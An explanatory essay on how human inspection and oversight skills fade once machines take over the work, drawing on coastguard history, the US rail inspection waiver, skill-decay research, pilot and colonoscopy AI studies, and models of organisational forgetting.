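# How fast human enforcement and oversight capacity decays after automation, and whether it can be rebuilt

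## What is being dismantled, and why does it come to look unnecessary?

Many public services exist to find and correct problems. Inspectors examine railway track, controllers keep aircraft apart, caseworkers check benefit claims and police officers stop speeding drivers. Machines now do a growing share of this work, and institutions have often let go of the people who used to do it. Psychologists, economists and safety engineers have studied how fast the human ability fades without use, and what it takes to restore it when the machine fails.

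The British coastguard is a small and fairly complete example. From 1978 it replaced most of its fixed lookouts, where watchers scanned the sea by eye, with radio and mobile patrols. In December 1991 the transport minister Patrick McLoughlin announced that the fixed watch on the Lizard peninsula in Cornwall would end too, and that coastguards would keep watch from a vehicle when the risk called for it (Hansard, 1991). In 1994, soon after the closures, a fishing boat sank off the Lizard and both of its crew died. According to the National Coastwatch Institution's *History*, local people decided to restore the watch themselves, and volunteers had reopened a lookout by that December. That account does not establish that a watcher would have saved the two men.

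### The four parts of oversight capacity

Oversight capacity is an institution's practical ability to detect, judge and correct failures or violations. It consists of skilled people, an organisation that trains and directs them, legal powers, and working equipment and records. Dismantling means removing any of these because an automated system seems to make them unnecessary.

Much of skilled people's ability is tacit knowledge, which nobody has fully written down and which newcomers pick up by working beside experienced colleagues. A CSX track inspector described some of it to the World Socialist Web Site in *US railroad CSX plans to reduce human track inspections following government waiver* (2026). The inspector said that measuring cars show exactly how far the rails have moved but cannot identify the shifting ballast or poor drainage that moved them. The outlet is partisan and the inspector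 had a job at stake, but the point is technical. The organisation runs the training pipeline, the sequence of recruitment, schooling and supervised practice that turns applicants into qualified staff. Legal powers let an inspector close a line or an officer issue a fine, and equipment and records show them where to look.

Skill decay is a person's loss of trained ability through lack of practice. Organisational forgetting is an organisation's loss of accumulated know-how through turnover, disuse or lost records. This can happen even while everyone who remains is still good at the job.

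The parts can disappear separately, so a count of one can mislead about the rest. The coastguard needed people to listen to its radio, and as it concentrated this work in its rescue centres, the regular staff there rose from 252 in 1975 to 386 in 1982 (Hansard 1982). The total number of coastguard stations also rose, from 376 in 1977 to 483 in 1997 (Hansard 1998), but that total combines rescue centres, sector bases and auxiliary stations. Anyone who judged the service by it would have seen growth during the twenty years in which the fixed lookouts closed.

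The parts of oversight capacity are also lost and restored at different speeds. A regulator can suspend a legal duty with one letter and restore it with another. Staff can be lost in a day, as when the US government dismissed striking air traffic controllers in 1981, but their successors arrive only as fast as they can be trained. Buildings and equipment fall somewhere in between. The lookout at Bass Point on the Lizard closed in 1992 and stood derelict for two years. According to the National Coastwatch Institution, volunteers kept a visual watch from the time they reopened it, although they had no electricity or heating for the first few weeks.

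### Four stages

Institutions usually dismantle human capacity in stages. At first the machine assists people who still do the whole job. Then the machine does the routine work and people supervise it. Later a small human fallback remains, made up of people who can take over the work, at a stated level of service and within a stated time, when the automation fails or the institution withdraws it. They keep the service going through manual or reduced procedures, known as degraded working, until the equipment returns to service. Finally the institution disbands the fallback.

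Engineers have a finer scale for the early stages, set out in the US National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) as ten levels of automation. At level one the computer offers no help. At level four it suggests a single course of action, at level five it carries out that suggestion if the human approves, at level six the human has a limited time to veto it, and at level ten the computer acts alone and ignores the human. The assisting stage corresponds roughly to levels two to four and the supervising stage to levels five to seven. The two fallback stages are not on the scale because it covers only who makes the decision, not how many capable people the institution still employs.

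American railroads are now moving from the first stage towards the second. Federal rules require inspectors to look over busy main track twice a week. In 2018 the Federal Railroad Administration (2025), the national rail safety regulator, began approving trials that combined fewer of these visual inspections with cars that automatically measure track geometry: the spacing, level and alignment of the rails. In October 2024 the Federal Railroad Administration still held that such measurement "is not a substitute for visual track inspections". Fourteen months later it granted a five-year waiver under which a railroad may halve visual inspections to one a week wherever it measures the track by machine at least monthly. The railroads had asked to go down to two a month, and the regulator will consider further cuts after the first year. On the day of the decision the US DoT placeholder

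In *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces New Temporary Waiver Program* (2025), the US Department of Transportation described the machines as a way to "assist safety inspectors", which is the language of the first stage.

Railroads use the permission differently. The track workers' union says CSX notified the regulator that it would start replacing some human inspections on 1 July 2026. The Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026) reports that Norfolk Southern's waiver took effect in August on its line through Altoona, Pennsylvania, but that the company kept its inspectors on their old schedule there and used the machines as a supplement. The two derailments near the town since then are therefore not evidence about the effect of fewer inspections.

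The coastguard largely replaced its visual watch with radio. In 1978 a minister explained the policy of extending radio coverage "in preference to the much less effective visual watch" (Hansard, 1978). By 1983 the government was defending a visual watch limited to "occasions of heightened risk" (Hansard, 1983), and by 1988 this was general practice around the coast (Hansard, 1988). The 1991 decision ended the fixed watch on the Lizard and cut the watch at two other Cornish lookouts to eight to ten hours a day between Easter and September.

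### Why each step looks reasonable

At the first stage, nobody loses anything. At the second, people and machines do the same work, and the people cost more. By the third, staff spend most of their shifts waiting, and a manager who has to find savings will consider cutting them early. In March 1991, McLoughlin estimated that closing all three Cornish lookouts would save about £38,000 a year, before the cost of vehicle patrols (Hansard, 1991). His answer included no estimate of what the watchers prevented, and he had not been asked for one.

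Failures also become rare, sometimes because the machine works. In *TGMS Waiver Petition*, Stephen Gordon (2025), a lawyer for the railroads' trade association, reports that geometry defects on the lines in the track trials fell from 3.08 per 100 miles before the programmes to 0.24 over the programmes' life. These lines were already better than the industry's systemwide figure of 5.91, but a fall of that size would make almost any manager question the need for a second weekly inspection.

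Successful prevention also leaves little evidence that it was needed. A dangerous coast with good watchers can have as few deaths as a safe one. Only withdrawing the watchers would show which kind of coast it is, and if accidents are rare, the answer may take years to appear. The rail regulator describes a similar problem, pointing out that a railroad that keeps its old inspection frequency produces no evidence that a lower one is safe. Public attention makes up for this lack of evidence only for a while. *Why do regulatory organizations fail?*, an essay on the sociologist Charles Perrow, observes that safety issues hold the public's interest for a limited time, while the interest of regulated companies persists. It also lists too few inspection staff among the faults Perrow found in American nuclear regulation.

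### Bainbridge's argument

The classic objection to this reasoning comes from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is about process plants, with examples from aircraft cockpits, where a human operator stands by to take over from automatic control.

Her argument starts with the designer, who sees the operator as unreliable and tries to remove him. The designer automates whatever he can specify. The operator is left with "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate", and must also monitor the machine and step in when it fails.

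Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator adjusts a process smoothly with few actions, whereas an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, making the output swing around its target. After a long period of only monitoring, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. Yet operators take over when something is wrong and unusual actions are needed, so they need to be more skilled than average at that moment. Knowledge also fades, because people retrieve what they use often. They learn how a process works by acting on it and seeing the result, and classroom teaching without practice does not replace this.

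An operator who must take over from a machine in a hurry also lacks a current picture of the process. Bainbridge notes that operators of manual plants might arrive a quarter or half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but an urgent takeover leaves no time for this.

Monitoring is no easier. Even motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens, so they need an alarm, and then somebody must notice when the alarm fails. If the computer makes decisions faster than a person can and uses more factors, the person cannot check those decisions as it makes them, which Bainbridge calls "an impossible task".

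The first people to monitor automated systems were former manual operators. Bainbridge reports a concern that the systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations of monitors could not be expected to have. A trial of reduced human work, such as the rail waiver, also begins with inspectors who learned under the old schedule. Even if results were good for five years, the regulator would learn little about inspectors who had known only the new schedule.

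Bainbridge recommends that operators regularly take hands-on control or, failing that, practice on simulators, though she warns that nobody can simulate an unknown fault. Contrary to ordinary budgeting practice, she concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human, may need the greatest investment in training.

The paper argues from other people's studies and gives no rate of skill loss. Not all of its argument applies to oversight. A track inspector or a licensing officer usually has hours or days, and Bainbridge thinks people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. The missing half hour therefore matters much less to them, but the loss of practice and the arrival of a generation that never had any matter just as much.

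According to the National Research Council, automation can let controllers handle more closely spaced aircraft, which leaves less time to recover from a failure, while faded skill and weaker awareness of the traffic make recovery take longer. Safety depends on how far the time available exceeds the time needed. The council presents this as a plausible hypothesis and concedes that nobody knew how much controllers' skills decline with disuse. It also allows for a net gain, since controllers who no longer predict flight paths in their heads may resolve conflicts better using the machine's predictions.

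### The case for dismantling

Machines are often much better at the job. Gordon quotes a federal appeals court, which cited the regulator's own finding that automated inspection at the railroad BNSF "identified two hundred defects for every one identified by visual inspection". The machines catch defects while they are small, so crews can repair them before they become dangerous. They also keep inspectors off live track, where trains kill and injure workers. An institution that keeps human inspection out of caution may be exposing its staff to a known danger to guard against a speculative one.

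People are poor at some oversight tasks. The National Research Council reports that controllers are weak at detecting unexpected, infrequent events and tend to see what they expect. Human enforcers can also be partial or corrupt. The essay on Perrow describes regulators captured by the industries they oversee, and police departments and zoning boards serving organised crime and land developers. Speed cameras remove some opportunities for bribery, although the people who decide where to put them might still take bribes.

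Money spent on standby staff is also unavailable to the rest of the service. The coastguard's record supports this argument. Between 1986 and 1994 the incidents it handled rose from 5,300 to 10,470 a year while deaths fell from 286 to 272, so deaths per hundred incidents fell from about 5.4 to 2.6. The MP Paul Tyler gave these figures while arguing against further cuts (Hansard, 1996). We can't tell from them which change helped, since better radio may simply have brought more minor incidents to the coastguard's notice, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that closing lookouts made the service worse overall.

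The strength of the rail figures depends on what one counts. The track workers' union maintains that machines can detect only 26% of track defects, which seems to contradict the court's ratio of two hundred to one. Both can be true if the union is counting types of defect and the court is counting individual defects found. Geometry cars find enormous numbers of faults in the position of the rails but miss cracked joints and defective ties. *The ironies of human factors (2025)*, which extends Bainbridge's idea, makes the related argument that the human variability engineers tend to treat as a fault also makes procedures and automation work in practice. A machine's accuracy on its own task is therefore weak evidence about the tasks it does not perform, though this does not show that every inspector is worth keeping.

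### When dismantling is right

The decision comes down to a comparison. Suppose a human fallback costs *c* a year, and *p* is the yearly chance of a failure that it would have handled. Let *L* be the extra harm done while no one can take over, and *R* the cost of rebuilding. Ignoring side benefits of the staff, dismantling pays when

*c* > *p* × (*L* + *R*).

A low failure rate makes *p* small. If rebuilding is cheap and quick, *R* is lower and *L* accumulates for less time. An adequate second automated system cuts *L* directly. Any one of these can be enough to make human standby unnecessary. Bainbridge accepts that when a process is simple and cheap to shut down, the machine should shut it down and no one needs to stand ready to run it by hand.

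The values are hard to know. The National Research Council urges extreme caution about reliability figures such as 0.997, because the uncertainty around an estimate so close to one is large and because analysts cannot list every way a system might fail. Its example is a construction worker who cut the power to New York's approach control centre with a backhoe. A second computer protects a service only if it fails independently of the first, and a power cut like this one can stop both.

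Rebuilding costs much more for some kinds of work than for others. Reversibility is the ability to return to human performance of a task at an acceptable cost and in an acceptable time. Coastal lookout work was quite reversible because volunteers could learn to keep watch. The National Coastwatch Institution now counts 2,800 volunteers at more than 60 stations, though it took three decades to reach that size. The volunteers use radar and automatic ship recognition as well as their eyes, according to Trinity House's *National Coastwatch*, so the restored service resembles the first stage more than the old lookouts. For harder work there may be a reversibility threshold, a level of lost capacity beyond which ordinary institutional effort can no longer restore it. Employers who now cite AI when they cut staff are guessing where that threshold lies.

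The American rail waiver contains such a bet. If machine-measured defects on a group of lines exceed 2.0 per 100 miles, or severe ones exceed 0.1, the railroad must return to the normal inspection frequency from the next inspection week. The regulator rejected the railroads' proposal to allow two bad months first. The trigger counts only geometry defects, so a rise in cracked joints would not set it off. The regulator may still pause the waiver on other grounds, such as derailments caused by the track. But none of the waiver's fourteen conditions sets a minimum number of inspectors, so a railroad that had cut its inspection staff to match the lighter schedule would have about a week to find enough inspectors for the normal one.

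## How fast do people lose a skill that a machine performs for them?

A railroad that had to return to its normal inspection schedule within a week would rely on people who had been doing the work half as often, or had stopped. How well they inspected would depend on how fast the skill fades, and Bainbridge gave no rate. Psychologists have measured the rate for other tasks, usually by teaching people a task, letting them go weeks or months without practice, and testing them again. Armies paid for much of this research because soldiers must stay ready for tasks they may never perform outside training. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of the research, points out that designers of automated systems have the same problem with manual skills that operators rarely need.

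### Loss per month of disuse

One experiment counts typing errors and another times a resuscitation, so reviewers convert the results to a common unit, the effect size:

*d* = (average score at the later test − average score at the end of training) ÷ standard deviation.

The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around the average. A *d* of −1 means that the average score has dropped by one standard deviation. Someone who finished training in the middle of the group would now perform at what was then the 16th percentile, and someone who finished at the 90th would perform at about the 61st.

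In the best-known pooled analysis, Arthur and colleagues (1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles and found almost no loss within a day without practice and a loss of about 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year. But Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, points out that half of those results came from gaps of a week or less and only 2% from gaps of over a year. The average loss also didn't grow steadily with time. It was about 1.0 after one to seven days, 0.65 after one to three months, and 1.4 after three to six months. People don't regain a skill by going longer without practice, so the dip presumably reflects different tasks in different studies.

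Wang's dissertation, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, covered only workplace-relevant training and found a smaller average loss of 0.38 across 111 results. It found no clear linear relationship between the loss and the length of disuse.

Tatel had far more material and treated time as a continuous quantity. The published version, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), covers 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports, all on skills that involve physical movement. For accuracy, the fitted loss after *m* months is roughly

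0.25 + 0.08*m* standard deviations.

For speed it is about 0.14 + 0.06*m*. Training had raised accuracy by about 1.5 standard deviations, so half of that gain is gone after about six and a half months. Losing half of the gain in speed takes about thirteen months.

| Months without regular use | Accuracy gain remaining | Speed gain remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 83% |
| 6 | 52% | 72% |
| 12 | 20% | 52% |

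*Estimates from Tatel's dissertation.*

These figures are averages over very different tasks, and they are poor predictors for any particular job. The length of disuse explained only about 14% of the variation between accuracy results. Only 14 of the 493 gaps in the main analysis exceeded a year. The straight line also implies that people lose all their accuracy within about sixteen months, which is hard to reconcile with older studies in which people quickly relearned a skill after decades away from it.

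A bigger problem for anyone planning a human fallback is that many of the subjects had only just learned the task. Tatel notes that most people leave training before their actions become automatic. A track inspector with twenty years' service is much more practised, so the table probably overstates how fast that inspector would decline. The table is a better guide to standby staff who take a course and then wait. In one study of such people, cited by Tatel, only 5% of medical students could pass a test of first aid and basic life support two years after qualifying in it.

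### Airline pilots

Airline pilots are a closer match to people who supervise machines, because they keep working while automation does much of the flying. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) describes a 2014 study in which Stephen Casner of NASA and his colleagues tested sixteen airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, with almost three quarters of those hours in aircraft with a flight management computer, which stores the route and guides the aircraft along it.

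The researchers first removed the automatic control in steps, until the pilots were flying by hand from the basic instruments. Only two of the sixteen pilots said they ever practised this, but most of the sixteen did it competently. On arrival they left the assigned course once in 48 opportunities. On the approach to the runway, one pilot strayed too far to the side and two too far from the glide path. Speed control was weaker when the pilots had to break off a landing and climb away, and in one of the hand-flown conditions they missed 12 of 32 speed assignments.

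The pilots did much worse when the researchers took away the flight management computer and asked them to navigate by radio beacons, which none had practised recently. Fifteen of the sixteen could still tune the equipment, but the pilots had trouble keeping track of where the aircraft was and what came next. Seven misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the landing, six then failed to fly the published heading, and three descended below the permitted height. One pilot made none of these errors.

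Casner's team also made instruments fail after switching off the system that would have warned the crew. Every pilot noticed the altimeter's odd behaviour, and the cockpit had another that was correct, but twelve followed the faulty one until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. Only nine worked out that a heading indicator was wrong. When the researchers corrupted every airspeed reading, fifteen pilots let the aircraft slow until the stall warning went off. Pilots who said they practised puzzling failures in regular training did no better than the rest, perhaps because airlines rehearse the same few failures.

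Nobody had tested these sixteen pilots before they began to rely on automation, so the experiment cannot show how much skill they lost. Pilots may never have been very good at diagnosing a false altimeter. A 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch and colleagues partly addresses this problem. They trained pilots to fly on instruments, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots' hand-eye skills had lasted well, but their ability to recall steps, calculate and picture the aircraft's position had clearly deteriorated.

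Hand skills also suffer. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly an approach by hand, without computed guidance, following the radio beams that mark the path to the runway. Captains and first officers from long-haul fleets, who make only a few flights a month, flew less precisely than those from short-haul fleets, who land often. Recent practice predicted precision better than total flying experience or time since flight school.

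The two results are compatible because the studies measured error differently. Casner's team counted only large errors, such as ten knots or 300 feet, while Haslbeck and Hoermann measured how far pilots deviated from the ideal path. A pilot out of practice can fly less precisely and still stay within Casner's limits. The fleet comparison also cannot isolate the effect of automation, since long-haul pilots lack practice partly because they make so few landings. But it is evidence against the idea that seniority protects people from losing skill, which matters to any institution that counts on its veterans to take over.

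### Why remembering and diagnosing fade sooner

Psychologists describe how practice can take a learner from thinking through each step, to applying the steps with fewer errors, to acting with almost no attention. Steering an aircraft or a car gets people to that final stage because it takes dozens of small corrections a minute, each with an immediate result. A checklist gives far less repetition because the pilot performs each step once per flight, and a forgotten step may give no sign of trouble until much later.

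Diagnosis is even harder to turn into a habit, because the person must recall how the parts of a system fit together, hold several readings in mind and notice when two of them contradict each other. When a flight computer does this thousands of times without a mistake, the pilot gets almost no practice, even while sitting in front of the same instruments.

In their pooled data, Arthur and colleagues also found more skill loss on mainly cognitive tasks (an average of 1.15 standard deviations) than on mainly physical ones (0.75). But they found that skill at continuous tasks, such as keeping a sight on a moving target, faded more than skill at tasks with a fixed sequence of steps. Earlier reviewers had concluded the opposite, as Wang later did. Arthur and colleagues suspected that their result arose because most of the continuous tasks in their sample were also cognitive. The difference between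 cognitive and physical tasks therefore has better support than any finer ranking of skills.

Oversight is mainly judging and diagnosing, so inspectors and caseworkers have little motor skill to fall back on. But they are under less time pressure than pilots, so they can look up a step they have forgotten.

### Doctors who work with AI

The most direct evidence on skill loss from AI comes from colonoscopy. A doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software analyzes the same video and marks suspicious spots on the screen. The standard measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

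*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares unaided colonoscopies at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after AI software arrived in late 2021. In the later period, the software was on for some days and off for others, so doctors who used AI regularly still did some examinations without it. The nineteen doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years' experience on average. Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age, sex and symptoms.

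If the fall was real and AI caused it, very experienced doctors lost about a fifth of their detection rate in three months, even though they were still doing the work. There are good reasons to doubt this. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the number of examinations had nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have been hurried or tired. The increase was unrelated to AI. It happened because Poland had suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that nobody recorded how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find and would have shown whether they were rushing.

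The study's own figures are also a reason for caution. With the software switched on, the same doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues conclude that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whom AI had already made worse. But a change in the workload or the patients could also have lowered the rate both with and without the software. Much of the fall in the rate without the software came from the five women among the nineteen doctors. Their rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the men's fell by 2.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change.

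*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence that doctors lose skill through AI. A larger trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026), reached a different result. It followed thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more.

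| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

*Detection rates from Pedersen and colleagues.*

Neither group was significantly better or worse after AI than before it. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times what they had been, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish figure was 0.69. The Norwegian result is therefore consistent with a modest decline but probably not with one as large as the Polish one, though the two figures are based on different measures and may not be fully comparable. If AI mainly makes doctors miss very small growths, a count that starts at five millimetres would not detect the effect.

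Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. The Polish doctors were switching between aided and unaided days, while the Norwegians had stopped using the software, so the effect may wear off once the software is removed. This is plausible but untested, because nobody measured the Norwegians' unaided performance while they were using AI. A short dip just after the removal would also disappear in an average over a hundred or more examinations. And the experienced Norwegians got no measurable help from the software, so they may have ignored it, in which case they had no reason to lose skill.

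Pedersen and colleagues also describe a study by Okumura and colleagues, who tracked doctors for three years after the software arrived and found no fall in unaided detection. Doctors who began with high detection rates improved. A commentary, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a "reassuring signal". Pedersen and colleagues are more cautious, because doctors may improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI.

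On balance, the clinical evidence does not establish that AI assistance erodes skill. The studies also covered only the mildest form of automation, in which doctors still handled the instrument and looked at every image, as an inspector does when a measuring car only assists. None of them examined doctors who had stopped doing colonoscopies because a machine did them.

### Lost skill, missing skill and wandering attention

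People can fail to take over from a machine for three reasons, and people often use "deskilling" for all three. They may have lost the skill, never learned it, or still have it but not be following the process closely enough to use it in time.

The four-month flying experiment is good evidence of loss because the same people passed one test and then did worse on another. Failure to learn is harder to study because there is no earlier score to compare. The European Society for Organ Transplantation's position paper, *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, uses the term "never-skilling" for clinicians who rely on AI before they have mastered the basics. Evidence from colonoscopy so far gives little support to this worry. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors who had trained with and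 without AI, and reported that those who had trained with it did better in their later work. The study included only six doctors, though, and software that points out polyps may teach a beginner what to look for. A system that completes the task and shows only the result would teach much less.

Inattention can look like lost skill on a test. Casner's team asked their pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. The pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time when the autopilot was flying, compared with 7% when they flew by hand from the basic instruments. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors and set off more stall warnings before they sorted out the false airspeed. This is a correlation among sixteen people, and it has more than one possible explanation. Years of inattention may have weakened the pilots' skills, or already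 weaker pilots may have found it harder to concentrate.

The Polish doctors may also have been inattentive. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it, and cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less over the screen when the software was helping. Osmani also doubted that people with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought their habits had more likely changed. If so, the doctors could probably recover faster than if they had to relearn a skill.

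The distinction affects which remedy an institution should pay for. Regular practice helps people who are losing a skill, but staff who never had it need full training. Quarterly simulator practice does little for a supervisor whose attention has drifted on a quiet night shift. Simulator studies of air traffic controllers address that problem more directly.

### How quickly a lost skill comes back

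People usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. The earliest evidence comes from psychologists who experimented on themselves, in several studies that Tatel describes. In 1906, Swift practised typing for 50 days, stopped for just over two years, then retrained for eleven days and compared his progress in the two periods. Other researchers typed daily for five months, and one of them, Hill, tested how fast he could relearn the skill after 25 years and again after 50, when he was over 80. Swift also taught two people to juggle and tested one of them six years after the previous test.

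The subjects of these experiments typically could not match their old performance on their first attempts, but they regained it in less time than they had taken to learn it. They had therefore retained more than a single test showed. However, each experiment had only one or two subjects, and the skills were simple and repetitive, with every mistake immediately visible. Typing and juggling are also the kind of hand skill that lasts best.

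Skills for harder work may not return as easily. Tatel cites research on soldiers who operate a tank's gun or missile launcher. Their knowledge of the procedures faded without practice, and simple refresher exercises often did not restore it. None of this evidence gives a retraining time for an inspector or a caseworker, but it suggests that a short course would restore the physical routine sooner than the judgement.

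Relearning also makes decay harder to measure. People improve during the test, so an average over many trials overstates their initial skill. For a human fallback, the first attempt matters most. A controller who needs two days of practice to regain full speed is very useful in a month-long outage, but much less useful in its first ten minutes.

The time saved also depends on having learned the skill before. Successors who never did the work by hand need the full original training and someone who can still teach it.

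## How fast does an organisation forget, and can the loss become permanent?

A track inspector who takes redundancy can still recognise poor drainage under a rail, but the railroad can no longer use that skill. Conversely, an organisation can keep its capacity for decades while individuals come and go, as long as newcomers learn from the colleagues who stay. The rates of skill loss that psychologists have measured in individuals therefore don't apply to a whole inspectorate. Economists have tried to measure organisational forgetting directly, mostly in factories.

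### Why an organisation can forget faster or slower than its members

*Organizational Forgetting* (Argote, 2013) lists several causes of forgetting: people leave, records go missing, technologies become obsolete or stop working, and social networks decay. A network can decay even if everyone stays. When a manager disbands a team of fraud investigators and moves them to different departments, they keep their skills for a while, but colleagues no longer know whom to ask about an odd case.

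A shortage of apprentices is harder to notice because it raises the average experience of the staff. Suppose inspectors serve for thirty years, and an inspectorate has equal numbers at every stage of that career. Ten years after it stops recruiting, it will still have two-thirds of its inspectors, and their average experience will have risen from 15 years to 20. But it will have no one in the first ten years of a career, and the people who could teach a new generation will be retiring every year.

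Written procedures and managers who know the work also slow forgetting. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011) describes research by Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski on strikes at two aircraft makers, McDonnell Douglas and Lockheed. Supervisors and managers took the strikers' places on the production line. Costs rose slightly around the time of each strike and soon returned to normal. The three economists took this to mean that individual workers had forgotten a little and the company had forgotten nothing. This is about the most favourable case possible, since strikes end and the same workers come back.

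### The standard model

Economists usually treat know-how as a stock that leaks:

know-how this month = *λ* × know-how last month + experience gained this month.

The retention rate *λ* is the fraction of last month's know-how that is still useful. If *λ* is 1, the organisation forgets nothing, and its know-how is the sum of all the work it has ever done. If *λ* is 0.96, it loses 4% of its know-how each month. After a year without work it has 0.96¹², or about 61%, left. Half is gone after 17 months, and about 9% remains after five years.

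An organisation that does less of the work also loses know-how, though more slowly. Suppose a railroad has inspected its track twice a week for many years and then switches to once a week. At the same retention rate, its know-how falls to about 81% of the old level after one year and 69% after two, and eventually approaches half.

Performance falls by a smaller proportion than know-how. In factories, the labour needed per unit commonly falls by a fixed percentage each time accumulated experience doubles. If that percentage is 20, a factory left with 61% of its know-how needs about 17% more labour per unit, which a manager might barely notice in a busy year.

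In this model the loss is never permanent as long as there is work and someone to do it. When the work resumes at its old pace, the gap between current know-how and its old level shrinks by the same 4% a month. The organisation that fell to 61% in a year is back at 76% after a year of normal work and at 85% after two.

### Ships and aircraft

The best-known estimates come from the American yards that mass-produced Liberty ships, which were simple cargo ships, during the Second World War. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, concluded that know-how gained through production "depreciates rapidly". They put the loss at 15–25% a month, according to a book by the physicist César Hidalgo quoted in the essay *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*. At that rate, a yard that stopped building ships would retain 3–14% of its know-how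 after a year.

Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, re-examined the same industry using data from the US National Archives and found a much slower rate of forgetting, one that "may well be zero". Hidalgo puts Thompson's figure at 3–6% a month.

Lanier Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* (2000) is about the production of one aircraft model, Lockheed's L-1011 TriStar. The labour needed to build each plane fell at first, as learning theory predicts, but rose again after Lockheed cut production in the 1970s. Benkard's estimates imply that Lockheed lost about 4% of its accumulated experience a month, the rate used in the worked example above.

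| Study | Loss per month | Know-how left after a year without work |
|---|---|---|
| Argote and colleagues, shipyards | 15–25% | 3–14% |
| Thompson, shipyards | 3–6%, possibly zero | 48–69%, possibly all |
| Benkard, aircraft | about 4% | about 61% |

*The last column follows from the monthly rates.*

The estimates differ so much because nobody can observe know-how directly. Researchers infer forgetting when recent production predicts today's productivity better than total past production does. Anything else that slows work after a lull, or while output is climbing again, looks like forgetting in the data. For example, a shipyard that switches to a different type of vessel needs more hours per ship even if its workers remember everything. Thompson's more detailed records made it possible to adjust for such changes.

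Kleiner and colleagues make a similar objection to Benkard. An aircraft maker raising its output often runs short of parts, and airlines with grounded planes may demand parts from planes still being built. When the three economists added strikes, shortages and grounded aircraft to their model of McDonnell Douglas's MD-80, it matched the actual costs closely without organisational forgetting. Their case is weaker for the TriStar because they had no data on parts shortages and used a substitute measure. Even so, Clement reports that forgetting played a much smaller role once they included these factors.

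The early shipyard figure is therefore a poor guide for planning, and 4% a month is better treated as a plausible rate than as one that applies to every organisation. None of these studies followed an organisation that had dismissed its workforce and then tried to start again, so the figures for a year without work are extrapolated from factories that were still producing.

### Departures count for more than rust

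Company-level data also can't distinguish between employees getting worse at their jobs and good employees leaving. *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (David and Brachet, 2011) separated the two by following individual paramedics through ambulance calls to injured people in Mississippi between 1991 and 2005.

David and Brachet replaced the single retention rate with three quantities. The first is the fraction of past experience that a paramedic who stays retains from one period to the next. The second is the fraction of a departed paramedic's experience that remains useful to the company through habits or records left behind. The third is the value of a new recruit's recent experience relative to a veteran's. The standard model assumes that the experience of paramedics who left is as useful as that of paramedics who stayed, and that a recruit's month of work is worth as much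 as a veteran's. Data on individuals let David and Brachet drop both assumptions, and they found that turnover contributed twice as much to forgetting as the fading of individual skill.

The ratio will vary between services. Ambulance companies have high turnover, so individuals have less time to lose skills through lack of practice. They must also send the nearest crew, so they can't compensate for a weak recruit by giving the hard cases to someone else. An inspectorate whose staff stay for decades would probably lose relatively more through lack of practice.

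Staff turnover and fading skills also need different remedies, which sometimes conflict. David and Brachet point out that flexible schedules may persuade people to stay, while strict schedules that prevent long gaps between shifts may keep their skills fresh. Refresher courses do nothing about departures. An institution that automates a task and lets its staff go suffers the more damaging form of forgetting, and without new recruits it has nothing to offset the loss.

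### From factories to inspectorates

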